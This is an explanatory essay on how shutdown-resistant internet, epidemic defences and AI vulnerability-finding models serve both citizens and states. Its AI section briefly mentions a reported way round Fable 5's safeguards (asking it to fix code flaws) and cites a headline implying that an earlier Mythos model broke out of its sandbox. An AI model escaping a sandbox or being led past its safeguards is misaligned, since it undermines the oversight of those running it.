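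Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, bypasses the gateway. A dish about the size of a computer monitor connects to satellites overhead, which relay the signal to ground stations elsewhere. SpaceX made the service available in Iran in 2022, and activists have smuggled in terminals since then. The usual estimate is 50,000 terminals, though The Independent's *Iran ‘jamming’ Starlink to stop horror of protest crackdown reaching the world* reports estimates above 100,000.

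Iran's 50,000 satellite terminals amount to one for every 1,800 people, and an activist quoted in NPR's *There's an internet blackout in Iran* (2026) thought only about half were in use that January. If each working terminal served 20 people, which is a guess, about half a million could get online, or 0.6 per cent of the population. That would be enough people to send videos of a massacre abroad, but too few for organisers to tell a city's residents where to meet.

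### Jammers, drones and prison

The government responded by interfering with the GPS signals that Starlink terminals use to work out their position and keep time with the satellites. These signals are very weak at ground level, so a nearby transmitter can drown them out or imitate them. In some districts terminals lost up to 80 per cent of the data packets they sent or received, while elsewhere they worked almost normally. A jammer on the ground has a limited range, so the police have to choose which neighbourhoods to cover.

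In October 2026 Iranian officials claimed to have neutralised Starlink during the January protests, according to Noovo Info's *Accès internet* (2026). They seem to have only partly succeeded, because footage still reached the outside world at the time, and Mahsa Alimardani told The Independent that most of it had probably gone out through Starlink.

The other approach is to find the owners. A dish needs a clear view of the sky, so the authorities have searched rooftops with drones. After the 2025 war, parliament made using Starlink a crime. Euronews (2026) reports penalties of six months to two years in prison for owning a terminal and up to ten years for importing more than ten. According to The Straits Times, sending out videos that the state considers a threat to national security can bring five years in prison, or 25 in wartime. Activists say some users could face execution.

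During the spring blackout, the police chief said his forces had seized 139 terminals and arrested 46 people for selling them. Police in the city of Yazd also blocked 61 bank accounts belonging to users (Arab News' *Iran declares Starlink ‘legitimate target’ as internet blackout enters second month*). If the country had 50,000 terminals, the police had found fewer than three in every thousand. Criminal sentences probably limited use more than the searches did, by discouraging people from buying a terminal or sharing one with neighbours. Most people also couldn't afford a terminal, which cost thousands of dollars on the black market.

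In January 2026 American officials arranged to smuggle thousands of Starlink terminals into Iran after the protests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Deutschlandfunk's *Iran nutzte amerikanisches "Starlink"-Satellitensystem bei Angriffen auf US-Truppen* (2026). The broadcast also cited a Washington Post report, based on unnamed insiders, that Iran had itself used Starlink in attacks on American troops. If both reports are right, protesters, the American government and the Iranian armed forces all relied on the same private network.

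### Who can switch off a satellite

A Starlink user owns the dish, but SpaceX decides where the satellites provide service, at what price and to whom. Musk said in 2023 that he had refused a Ukrainian request in September 2022 to extend coverage to Sevastopol, in Russian-occupied Crimea, for an attack on the Russian fleet. Agreeing, he said, would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Reuters reported in July 2025 that he had also ordered engineers in September 2022 to cut coverage in parts of Ukraine that its army was trying to retake. SpaceX disputed that report.

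There were reasonable arguments for refusing to help with the Crimean attack, including the risk of a wider war. But a businessman in another country decided whether an elected government could carry out part of its plan to defend itself from invasion.

In Iran the same power has so far helped the protesters. Activists found in January 2026 that SpaceX had apparently stopped charging Iranian users. SpaceX didn't confirm this to NPR, but the White House said that President Trump had discussed Iran's internet with Musk. Ahmad Ahmadian, whose organisation helps Iranians get online, welcomed the free service but worried that the technology "depends on the whims of one individual".

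Access to Starlink during a shutdown depends heavily on SpaceX, as a comparison with India shows. In December 2024, after security forces found what looked like a Starlink dish among weapons seized in the state of Manipur, Musk said Starlink's beams were turned off over India, which had not yet licensed the service. Iran has never licensed it either, but SpaceX let people connect there anyway. Manipur's residents had lived through months of government internet shutdowns during ethnic violence, but no American president asked Musk to connect them.

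International rules favour governments. In 2023 a board of the United Nations' telecommunications agency sided with Iran and asked the United States and Norway, which had registered Starlink's satellites, to stop unauthorised service in Iran, but the service continued. According to *Iran's War on Starlink Has Entered a New Phase* (Hakamian, 2026), an article published by an exiled opposition group, Iran summoned Norway's ambassador in October 2026.

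Van der Geest (2026), in *What Iran's Internet Shutdown Reveals About Starlink*, argues that states have always been able to interfere with satellite links by jamming signals, seizing equipment and punishing owners. That is true, but each of these is harder than discarding traffic at one gateway. Satellites that connect directly to ordinary phones would make the government's task harder still, because there would be no dish to find. Iran says it has begun work on its own satellite service, which it would presumably control as fully as it controls its cables.

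### Russia's drone defence

Russia's mobile shutdowns became common in May 2025, around the Victory Day parade in Moscow. Monitors counted 37,166 hours of outages that year, more than in any other country, and by March 2026 the authorities were restricting mobile internet in an average of 63 regions a day, according to The Moscow Times' *Mobile Internet Outages Hit St. Petersburg After Days of Disruptions in Moscow* (2026). The official reason is that Ukrainian drones can use mobile networks to navigate or find targets, which would mean that a shutdown protects the whole population from attack.

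Drones guided through mobile networks are a real danger. In June 2025 Ukraine hid drones in lorries near Russian air bases and steered them through Russian networks to destroy bombers on the ground. Some shutdowns have coincided with attacks. Mobile internet failed in St Petersburg on 9 March 2026 after the governor of the surrounding region had warned of drones, and he later announced that one had been shot down. Wired connections often keep working during shutdowns, as one would expect if the shutdowns were aimed at drones.

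Another measure seems intended to stop drones. A Russian SIM card that returns from a foreign network loses mobile data for up to 24 hours, unless its owner solves a puzzle or phones the operator to show that a person is using it (Jacobs, in *Russia is cutting mobile data for travelers for up to 24 hours*). This annoys travellers and people living near borders, but it seems poorly suited to stopping protests.

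Jacobs, however, reports that telecom analysts think most Ukrainian drones rely on satellite navigation or internal guidance, so cutting mobile data wouldn't stop them. The digital rights group Access Now says in *When repression meets resistance* that many of the cuts took place where there had been no drone attacks. Antoniuk reports in *Moscow faces internet disruptions as foreign leaders gather for summits* (2026) that the government also restricted mobile internet in central Moscow for two international summits in October 2026. Officials may have feared drones there too, but they were protecting presidents and their guests.

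The shutdowns can also leave residents more exposed to the drone attacks they are meant to prevent. Many Russians learn of an approaching drone from Telegram or an emergency app, and some regions don't sound their sirens. Antoniuk (2026), in *Russia's internet shutdowns disrupt warnings about incoming drone attacks*, found that some alerts arrive after the strike or not at all. Whether the shutdowns save more people than they endanger depends on how many drones they divert, and there are no public figures on this.

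Russia's whitelist of services that stay online during shutdowns fits both explanations, security and control of the public. A deputy in the Russian parliament said it would cover 99 per cent of services, meaning those that nobody could use to control drones or organise terrorism, such as banks, taxis and pizzerias (Aktuálně.cz's *Ruský režim zavádí "bílé seznamy", lidem neočekávaně vypadává internet*). It would be hard to control a drone through services like these, but the list also includes the state-backed messenger Max and has left out Telegram and WhatsApp, so in a shutdown people have to use the messengers the state can watch. Like Russia, Iran cut mobile data but not wired connections when it faced protests in 2022, because a crowd in the street depends on its phones.

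Researchers quoted in the Kyiv Independent's *What Russia’s internet blackouts reveal about Putin’s endgame* think the shutdowns are really meant to control protest. The outlet is Ukrainian and Russia has had no large protests for the shutdowns to suppress, so this remains a judgement about intentions. The legal powers are easier to establish. *Moscow residents turn to pagers, printed maps as Russia enforces internet 'whitelist'*, also in the Kyiv Independent, reports that a law now requires operators to suspend service when the Federal Security Service, the main domestic security agency, asks them to. Even if every shutdown so far was meant only to stop drones, the agency now has a tested way to disconnect a city during a protest.

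Internet shutdowns hurt a government politically. The Irish Times' *‘Nothing works’: Russians react as intelligence services shut down the internet* (2026) reports complaints from schoolchildren, lifestyle bloggers, pro-war reporters and even regional governors. In *Map shows scale of Russia's growing internet crackdown*, a man in the Vologda region told Pedler (2026) that he had been communicating with his mother by changing the name of his Wi-Fi network.

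### Do shutdowns reduce protest?

Access Now counted 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024. Myanmar had 95, India 65 and Iran 11. Fourteen targeted satellite internet, up from four in 2024. The total leaves out most shutdowns by Russian authorities, because Access Now had catalogued only 20 of them so far and thought the real number was in the hundreds or thousands. A blocked app and a three-month national blackout each count as one shutdown, so the total is a poor measure of how much access people lost.

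Researchers disagree about whether these shutdowns achieve their purpose. *Technology of Liberation or Control?*, a study of Myanmar after the 2021 coup, found that cutting internet access reduced demonstrations in the first months, but not other kinds of conflict. The effect disappeared as the regime tightened its control of online speech. Over the longer term, places with more internet access had more political violence and more military control, apparently because the internet was no longer much use to protesters but still helped the army.

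In India, however, Schiller's *Disconnecting Dissent* found that riots increased where shutdowns between 2012 and 2022 actually cut off access. Because officials cut the internet where they expect trouble, the study compared blocked areas with subdistricts that officials had also meant to block but that still picked up a signal from towers in the next district.

An earlier Indian study, *Of Blackouts and Bandhs*, may help to explain this. It found that during shutdowns people turned from peaceful protest to violence, which needs less coordination, though shutdowns had only a weak and "highly inconsistent" effect on peaceful protest. Organisers of a peaceful march have to tell thousands of people when and where to meet and persuade them to stay calm, while a few dozen angry people on the same street can start a riot without doing either.

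The Internet Society's *Internet Shutdowns* (2026) says there is no evidence that shutdowns achieve their goals. The Myanmar study offers some evidence that they can, at least for a few months. Iran's protests also faded in January 2026, but security forces were killing thousands of people at the time, so nobody can say how much the blackout contributed.

A shutdown that doesn't reduce protest may still help a ruler. It can keep soldiers in one city from hearing that those in another have refused to shoot, although this effect would be very hard to measure. It can also hide what soldiers do. Access Now found that 70 of the shutdowns in 2025 coincided with grave human rights abuses. One was in Tanzania, where the authorities cut the internet for five days during the October election and security forces shot people in the streets and in their homes. Residents filmed the killings anyway, and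 the activist Maria Sarungi says their recordings became essential evidence once the connection returned.

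## Defences against epidemics

A virus infects ministers and dissidents alike, so in an epidemic a government and its opponents have unusually good reason to want the same defences. Some stop the virus from reaching people, while others identify who is infected and whom they have met. Either kind can protect a whole population, but records of people's movements and meetings are also useful to a government that fears protest.

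### Masks, clean air and vaccines

An N95 mask costs about a dollar and filters out at least 95 per cent of even the hardest-to-catch particles. The wearer decides when to put it on, it protects the wearer even if nobody else has one, and it records nothing. An air filter or a germicidal lamp protects everyone in a room, and its owner can do little harm with it beyond turning it off. Vaccines have to be made in factories, so governments and manufacturers decide who gets them first, but nobody can take away the protection after the injection.

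The effect of these defences in daily life is less certain. Jason Abaluck and colleagues (2022) promoted masks in randomly chosen villages in Bangladesh. Mask-wearing rose from 13 to 42 per cent, and confirmed Covid infections with symptoms fell by about 9 per cent. The research network Cochrane (2023) reviewed randomised trials and found little or no clear benefit from promoting masks. Its editor-in-chief called the result inconclusive, partly because many people in the trials had not worn the masks.

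Ultraviolet light has done very well in tests that measure live microbes in the air. Far-UVC lamps use a short wavelength that damages microbes but barely penetrates human skin, so they can shine on people in a room. Eadie and colleagues (2022) continuously released bacteria into a room-sized chamber and found that the lamps cut the number of live bacteria in the air by 98 per cent. Buonanno and colleagues (2024) found that the lamps reduced an airborne virus by more than 99 per cent in a room where people were cleaning mouse cages.

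Results are less impressive in trials that count sick people. Shoubridge and colleagues (2025) put ordinary germicidal lamps in shared areas of four Australian care homes. They found no clear reduction in respiratory infections on their main measure, though a secondary analysis suggested about 12 per cent fewer. The best early result came from schools near Philadelphia in 1941, where measles infected about 13 per cent of susceptible pupils in classrooms with lamps and 54 per cent in those without. Later school trials did worse, probably because children also caught measles on buses and at home, where there were no lamps.

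Governments can combine a blocking defence with tracking. Many required people to show proof of Covid vaccination at restaurants or borders, although the vaccine works just as well without a certificate. In 2011 the CIA used a vaccination campaign in Abbottabad, Pakistan, to try to get DNA from Osama bin Laden's household. Militants later banned polio vaccinators from areas they controlled, so the operation also harmed uninvolved children.

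### The case for tracking

Suppose each infected person infects three others on average (the figures in this example are invented). If masks and clean air prevent half of these infections, each case leads to 1.5 more, and a single case leads to about 58 new cases in the tenth round of infection. If health workers also trace contacts fast enough to prevent 40 per cent of the remaining infections, each case leads to 0.9 more and the outbreak dies out.

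Health workers stopped the SARS epidemic of 2003 without a vaccine by isolating patients and tracing their contacts. The disease stopped circulating after infecting about 8,000 people. Patients mostly spread it once they were visibly ill, which made tracing much easier than it later was for Covid. When a traveller brought Ebola to Nigeria in 2014, tracers followed about 900 contacts with some 18,500 home visits, and held the outbreak to 20 cases in a country that includes one of the world's largest cities. Even smallpox persisted in India, despite an excellent vaccine, until health workers searched house to house for patients and vaccinated the people near them.

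Those tracers relied largely on interviews. Covid tracers in China, South Korea, Taiwan and Israel could also use security footage, card payments and phone locations, according to a report quoted in *A Survey of Requirements for COVID-19 Mitigation Strategies. Part I* (2020). After an outbreak in Seoul's nightclubs in May 2020, phone companies gave the city a list of more than 10,000 people who had been nearby. Some of the clubs were popular with gay men, who feared that getting tested would reveal their sexuality to their families and employers. The city began offering anonymous tests, and many more people came forward. Tracing works better when people trust that nobody will use the results against them, so limits on the data can help control the disease.

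Some useful ways of tracking disease don't identify anyone. Laboratories can find a virus in a district's sewage without knowing who shed it. In *d/acc*, Buterin imagines an epidemic in 2042 in which pocket devices test the air and people share the readings through software that hides their identities. In his story, it is enough that 60 per cent of people put on a mask when the device beeps or stay at home when they test positive for the epidemic to end, though nobody has shown that this would work. An official who seized the readings would learn which rooms were infectious but very little about who had been in them.

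### Red codes in Henan

From February 2020, Chinese cities and provinces introduced compulsory health codes that tracked people by name. *Apps Against the Spread* (2020) describes them as QR codes inside widely used apps such as WeChat and Alipay. The system estimated a person's risk of infection from health information and travel history. People with a green code could travel and enter public places, while those with a red code could do neither and might be quarantined for weeks. A government system set the colour shown on the phone, and people had little means of checking the reason for it or appealing.

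In April 2022 four rural banks in Henan province stopped letting customers withdraw their money. Tham (2022) put the frozen deposits at $178 million or more, while Hong Kong Free Press' *China Covid pass system allegedly used to block protest* (2022) cited an estimate of up to $1.5 billion. Hundreds of depositors protested in the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, in late May, and planned to return on 13 June.

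*China's bank run victims planned to protest*, a CNN report by Gan, describes what happened to one of them, a technology worker named Liu. He arrived from Beijing the day before with a negative test and a green health code, which turned red when he scanned the QR code at the station exit. Police took him to a quarantine hotel, where about 40 depositors spent the night. The next afternoon officials escorted him onto a train home and excused him from scanning any codes on the way, because a red code would have kept him out of the station. They probably would not have done this if they had thought he was infectious.

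The depositors exposed the scheme with a test. One of them photographed a Zhengzhou code and shared it online. Qiu, a teacher in another province, scanned the photograph at home and his health code turned red, but when he scanned it with his wife's phone, the result was green. Depositors also told Tham that some people with no money in the banks had registered to travel to Henan and kept their green codes. Hong Kong Free Press reports that the authorities first suggested a database glitch, which doesn't explain why the fault affected only the banks' customers.

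After a national outcry, investigators announced that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors, 871 of whom were outside Henan. According to China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal*, Feng Xianbin, who headed a department of the city's epidemic command centre, made the decision with his deputy, Zhang Linlin. Feng lost his posts and Zhang was demoted. Two other officials and a manager at the city's data company received demerits for carrying it out. Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga* quotes a lawyer who pointed out that these were internal Party punishments. The announcement left out how the officials had obtained the banks' customer lists.

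Five people had therefore restricted the movements of 1,317. Under the older ticket alerts, police still had to send officers to take a petitioner off a train, but station staff and shopkeepers enforced the health codes. Some of them might have sympathised with somebody trying to recover her savings, but they had no reason to refuse, because as far as they knew they were keeping out an infectious person.

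The central government seems not to have wanted the codes used this way. The National Health Commission told Tham that officials could assign codes only for epidemic control, and even Hu Xijin, former editor of a nationalist state newspaper, warned that abuse would erode public support for the codes. But in July, two weeks after the punishments, more depositors' codes turned red on the eve of another planned protest (Sixth Tone, *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code*, 2022). The city blamed a system upgrade, and some codes turned green within minutes of a call to its hotline.

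The health codes delayed the protests but did not end them. Thornton writes that several thousand depositors gathered outside the central bank's Zhengzhou branch that summer, and that police and men in white shirts beat many of them. China dropped most checks of the codes in December 2022.

### Two ways to record a meeting

Contact-tracing apps record which phones have been near each other, so that people can learn if someone they met was infected. Singapore's government launched TraceTogether in March 2020, and *BlueTrace* (Bay, Kek and colleagues, 2020) explains its design. Apple and Google built a rival system into their phones, and *Exposure Notifications Frequently Asked Questions* (Google and Apple, 2020) describes it. In both designs, phones exchange codes over Bluetooth, a short-range radio link, and change those codes every 10 to 20 minutes so that strangers can't follow a phone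 around. The table shows what happens when Amina meets Bilal and later tests positive.

| Step | TraceTogether | Apple and Google |
|---|---|---|
| Joining | The health authority's server stores each user's phone number with a random user number | Each phone creates its own keys, and the server gets no name or number |
| Meeting | The phones swap and store codes that only the health authority can decrypt | The phones swap and store random codes |
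| Positive test | Amina uploads the codes her phone has collected from other people | Amina uploads the keys to the codes her own phone sent out |
| Warning | Officials decrypt Bilal's code, look up his number and call him | Bilal's phone downloads the keys, finds a match and warns him |
| What the server's data reveal | Amina met Bilal, at what time and for how long | Somebody tested positive |

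In both systems, the record of Amina's meeting with Bilal stays on their two phones until she tests positive. In Singapore she then uploads a list of the people she met, and the authority holds the only key that can turn it into phone numbers. Under the other design she uploads no such list, and the match takes place on Bilal's phone. The health authority may receive the day and length of his contact and the strength of the signal, but not his identity. Police who seized both phones might in principle work out that their owners had met, but they couldn't do this for a whole city by demanding the contents of a server.

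Bay and colleagues had medical reasons for involving officials. Bluetooth can't detect whether Amina met Bilal in a park or in a stuffy room, but a tracer can ask her. Tracers can also explain to a frightened person what to do next, and check the contacts of contacts before anyone else falls ill. An automatic warning can't do any of this, and its recipient can ignore it.

Several Singaporean ministers had promised that TraceTogether data would be used only to trace Covid contacts, as an opposition member recalled in a speech published by The Workers' Party (2021). But in January 2021 a junior minister told parliament that police could obtain the data for criminal investigations under the Criminal Procedure Code, which covers data of any kind (Tan (2021), *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*). The minister in charge of the programme said he had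 forgotten about that law when he gave his assurance.

After a murder in May 2020, Singapore's police asked for data from the contact-tracing app TraceTogether, but got nothing useful because the suspect had not installed it (Ministry of Home Affairs, 2021). The ministry argued that after a terrorist attack, a contact log might identify the other plotters in time to prevent a second attack. This is a serious argument, but the same search could identify everyone who had met the organiser of an illegal march. In February 2021 parliament limited police use of the data to seven categories of serious crime, including murder, kidnapping and rape. The home affairs minister later reported that police had made no further requests (Shanmugam, *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Use of TraceTogether Data*). By February 2024 the government had deleted all the data except those from the murder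 case, which police will keep indefinitely in case of a legal challenge (Ministry of Digital Development and Information, *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry*, 2024).

Singapore's government seems to have kept to its new law, but residents' protection depended on that law, which parliament could quickly amend. Apple and Google's design gave stronger protection because it created no central list of meetings.

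It also put the two companies in charge. They decided which apps could use the system, accepted only those from public health authorities, and kept the power to turn it off region by region. *Apple and Google flex privacy muscles* (Meyer, 2021) reports that in April 2021 they blocked an update to the health service's app for England and Wales because it would have collected location data. The refusal protected users' privacy, but it also let two American companies overrule an elected government on how to fight an epidemic.

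The private design still seems to have prevented a lot of illness. Wymant and colleagues (2021) compared areas of England and Wales with higher and lower use of the app, and estimated that it prevented between 284,000 and 594,000 cases in the last three months of 2020. About 28 per cent of the population used it regularly. A contact app records a meeting only if both people use it, so if users were spread evenly, it would have recorded just 8 per cent of meetings. In Singapore nearly 80 per cent of residents had joined by January 2021, enough to cover about 60 per cent of meetings on the same assumption. Any government therefore has a reason to make such an app compulsory, and Singapore did so for entry to many public places later that year.

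### One mask, two uses

A mask that keeps out a virus also hides part of the face from cameras. In October 2019 Hong Kong's government banned face coverings at protests, with penalties of up to a year in prison. Nine months later it made masks compulsory in public places because of Covid. The city's highest court upheld the protest ban in December 2020, while the health rule was in force. The two rules could therefore conflict for protesters, although the ban allowed face coverings for people with a reasonable excuse, such as a medical one.

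The epidemic also made masks less useful against cameras. In July 2020 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested pre-pandemic facial recognition software on photographs with masks drawn on. The best programs failed to match about 5 per cent of masked faces, compared with 0.3 per cent of unmasked ones, and many others failed on 20 to 50 per cent. Widespread mask-wearing gave developers a strong reason to improve their software, and later that year the institute found that newer programs made fewer errors.

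The American state of North Carolina passed its mask law in 1953. It was aimed at the Ku Klux Klan, whose members hid their faces while they terrorised Black residents. The state added a health exemption in 2020. In 2024, after protests over the war in Gaza, legislators tried to remove the exemption, but people with weak immune systems objected. The final law allows medical masks that prevent the spread of disease, and lets police tell wearers to take them off briefly for identification. Nassau County, near New York City, passed a ban the same year with exemptions for health and religion. Police can't see whether someone has a weak immune system, so a sick protester who also wants to hide her identity from them may have to explain why she is wearing a mask.

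In September 2025 California's legislature applied the idea of a mask ban to government officers. Federal immigration agents had been making arrests with their faces covered, and the state banned most masks for officers on duty but still allowed medical ones. Supporters wanted people to be able to identify an officer who abused them, while the federal government said its agents needed protection from harassment and attacks on their families. In February 2026 a federal judge blocked the ban for federal agents because the law did not apply to California's state police.

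## AI models as defensive tools

AI models now find many of the flaws in widely used programs. Repairing one such flaw can protect a billion phones whose owners never hear about it, whereas a mask protects its wearer and perhaps the people nearby. AI models can also help people directly, for example by checking a suspicious message or explaining a legal threat. Who gains depends on who may use the models, whose devices receive the repairs, and what attackers can do with their own models.

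### How a model finds a flaw

Nearly every large program contains errors, and some let an attacker steal data or take over the machine. Engineers call such an error a vulnerability, and a method of using it an exploit. Testers have long looked for vulnerabilities by fuzzing, or feeding a program millions of random or slightly altered inputs to see which ones make it crash. Fuzzing often misses errors that appear only with one rare combination of values.

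A language model can also read the code. It might find, for example, that a programmer assumed no file would ever have more than 65,535 sections. The model then writes a file that breaks the assumption, opens it on an isolated test machine, and revises it until the program fails. Attackers and defenders do much the same work up to this point, after which the model can write either an exploit or a patch to repair the flaw.

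In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), one had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another had been in the video program FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to give an ordinary user complete control of a machine. The software's maintainers have since patched all of those flaws.

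### Who could use the strongest models

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in free use, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source groups, which maintain much of the code that large companies depend on.

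By June the early partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would get access. Many of these organisations work in power, water, health care and communications. Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The selection therefore favoured large institutions, but it did so because many people depend on them.

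OpenAI set up two levels of access in August under a programme called Daybreak. Daybreak Blue offers general-purpose models for work such as reviewing code and checking patches, while Daybreak Red offers models trained to develop exploits and test defences. Applicants must prove their identity, accept monitoring and make legal declarations about their work, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches*. In OpenAI's own test of advanced requests, the specialised model completed 95 per cent. The general model completed 2 per cent through Daybreak Blue and 1.5 per cent with its ordinary safeguards.

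In September OpenAI rated its new model GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to offer Astra widely but limit its advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers at first, then extend access to them through Daybreak Blue. Fortune (2026) reports that the group included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, but that OpenAI declined to name the organisations. Outsiders therefore couldn't check who had access to these capabilities.

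Both companies have since widened access. In October Anthropic opened a three-level verification programme, and security professionals on any paid plan can apply. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the newest version at $8 and $40 per million tokens, 68 per cent less than Mythos Preview. Business customers outside the programme can use this version through a tool that scans their code for flaws, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised version of Astra, to selected Daybreak Red customers and said it would extend access to the rest (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026)).

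These rules suit a bank better than an opposition movement. Neither company offers its models in Iran, Russia or mainland China, so a programmer who protects activists in Tehran can't openly apply. An exile could, but she would have to tell an American company who she was. Anthropic also keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default to detect misuse, which is sensible but creates a record that a government might demand.

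### Three weeks without Fable

In June 2026 the US government showed that it could also cut off access to AI models. Anthropic had just released Mythos 5 to vetted partners and Fable 5, a version with stronger safeguards, to the public. On 12 June the government ordered it to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everybody because it couldn't check its users' nationality, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*.

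Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way to get round Fable's safeguards that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. The company said that the flaws found this way were minor and that other public models could find them too. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

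About two weeks later, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to around 100 American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The government lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June. By then, Anthropic had tightened its safeguards and offered the government more early access to its models. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

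The models were only days old, so few people can have depended on them. But a similar order could do much more harm to a foreign hospital that had relied on such a model for a year. The sequence in which users regained access also matters, because it protected American organisations first.

A government that gets a model before anyone else could use it to break into networks as well as to defend them. American agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to report a flaw or keep it secret for their own operations. No public evidence shows that they have kept secret any flaws found by Mythos or Astra.

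### Two phones and a seven-month window

The companies hope that defenders will fix the worst flaws before attackers get similarly skilled models. Many of those attackers will probably use open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two from China in the summer of 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as the best closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. Through most of 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months.

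The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a website. The higher figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, including one with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in that attack as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. The simulated networks had no defenders, so a real company might be harder to attack.

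Suppose a restricted model finds a flaw in a phone's software on day 0, and an open-weight model of similar skill appears 4 to 7 months later. The other dates in the table are invented.

| Day | Phone that still gets updates | Phone that no longer gets updates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A vetted researcher finds the flaw and tells the phone's maker | The same flaw is present |
| 30 | The maker publishes a patch | No patch arrives, but the published one shows attackers where the flaw is |
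| 40 | The phone installs the patch | Skilled attackers may have an exploit |
| 120 to 210 | The open-weight model can find the flaw, but it no longer works on this phone | Far more people can find and exploit the flaw |
| 1,000 | Still protected from this flaw | Still vulnerable |

The owner of the newer phone is at risk for 40 days, mostly while few people know about the flaw. The owner of the older phone may be worse off than if nobody had looked for the flaw. Attackers routinely compare a program before and after a patch to see what changed, and a language model can speed up the comparison. The danger to the older phone's owner therefore rises on day 30, months before the open-weight model arrives.

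About 42 per cent of active Android devices ran versions older than 13 in December 2025, according to Google's figures, and Google had stopped issuing security patches for those versions. Most people with older phones can't afford to replace them every few years, so the protection that a restricted model provides reaches richer people first and may never reach some poorer ones.

Even on supported devices, four months may not be enough. Anthropic says that checking, reporting and patching flaws is now harder than finding them. CyberScoop cites a joint report by three security organisations warning that defenders are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term. CyberScoop also reports that users of Anthropic's scanning tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. At that rate, patching 10,000 flaws would take a little over three months. But the easiest patches usually come first, new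 flaws keep turning up, and every device still has to install the updates.

The lag is uncertain. If it holds for Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent would appear between August and November 2026, but AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April. An open model with the same average skill might also miss a particular flaw. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that every other leading model it had tried missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found.

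### One patch for dissidents and rulers

A published patch protects everybody who installs it. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox, the browser on which Tor Browser is built. Many people use Tor Browser to evade censorship, so repairing the flaws makes it harder for a secret police force to break into a dissident's computer. But the force's own staff may use Firefox too, and the same repairs would help protect their files from the dissident's friends.

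Opponents of a government sometimes break into its computers. In August 2021 a group called Edalat-e Ali hacked the security cameras at Evin prison in Tehran and released footage of guards beating prisoners. The head of Iran's prisons apologised. The same year, a Belarusian group called the Cyber-Partisans copied police and passport databases and used them to expose officials. If an AI model had found the flaws in these systems first and the authorities had patched them, the public might have seen none of this.

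Developers cannot write a security patch that benefits only decent people. Most large projects publish their code, so any government ministry can download the repaired version. A company that tried to hide a patch from one government would also leave that country's citizens exposed.

Patches may still help subjects more than rulers, at least against spyware. A recent phone updates itself within days or weeks, while a ministry may put off an update for months because it could break an old program. A ministry also has thousands of machines, and an intruder may need only one unpatched server. A dissident usually has just a phone and perhaps a laptop to update. But the ministry can keep its most sensitive files off the internet and pay specialists to guard the rest, and many dissidents have old phones.

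AI also affects the cost of spyware. The search for flaws in Linux with GPT-6 Cyber cost $1.2 million, according to a TechCrunch report cited in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. OpenAI says the model developed exploits for 948 vulnerabilities, or about $1,300 each. This figure isn't comparable to the $65,000 that NSO once charged to spy on a phone, because taking over an iPhone remotely usually requires several unknown flaws that work together, and many Linux flaws are useful only to someone who already has an account on the machine. If the price of a working chain of exploits did fall to about $1,300, a government could afford to spy on many more people than just its leading opponents.

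### Models that nobody can recall

An open-weight model has some of the features that make encryption a good defence for subjects. People who run one on their own hardware control what it does, and no company records their questions. A government can't make the developer switch off copies that people have already downloaded. People who had built tools on Fable 5 lost them on 12 June 2026, but they could have kept using tools built on an open-weight model.

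Using such a model can also be very cheap. AISI estimated costs for pairs of models on tasks that both models in the pair could reliably solve. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, while DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, about one forty-fifth as much. These estimates use the prices that developers charge to run the models on the developers' computers, so they don't apply to somebody who runs a model on her own computer to keep her questions private.

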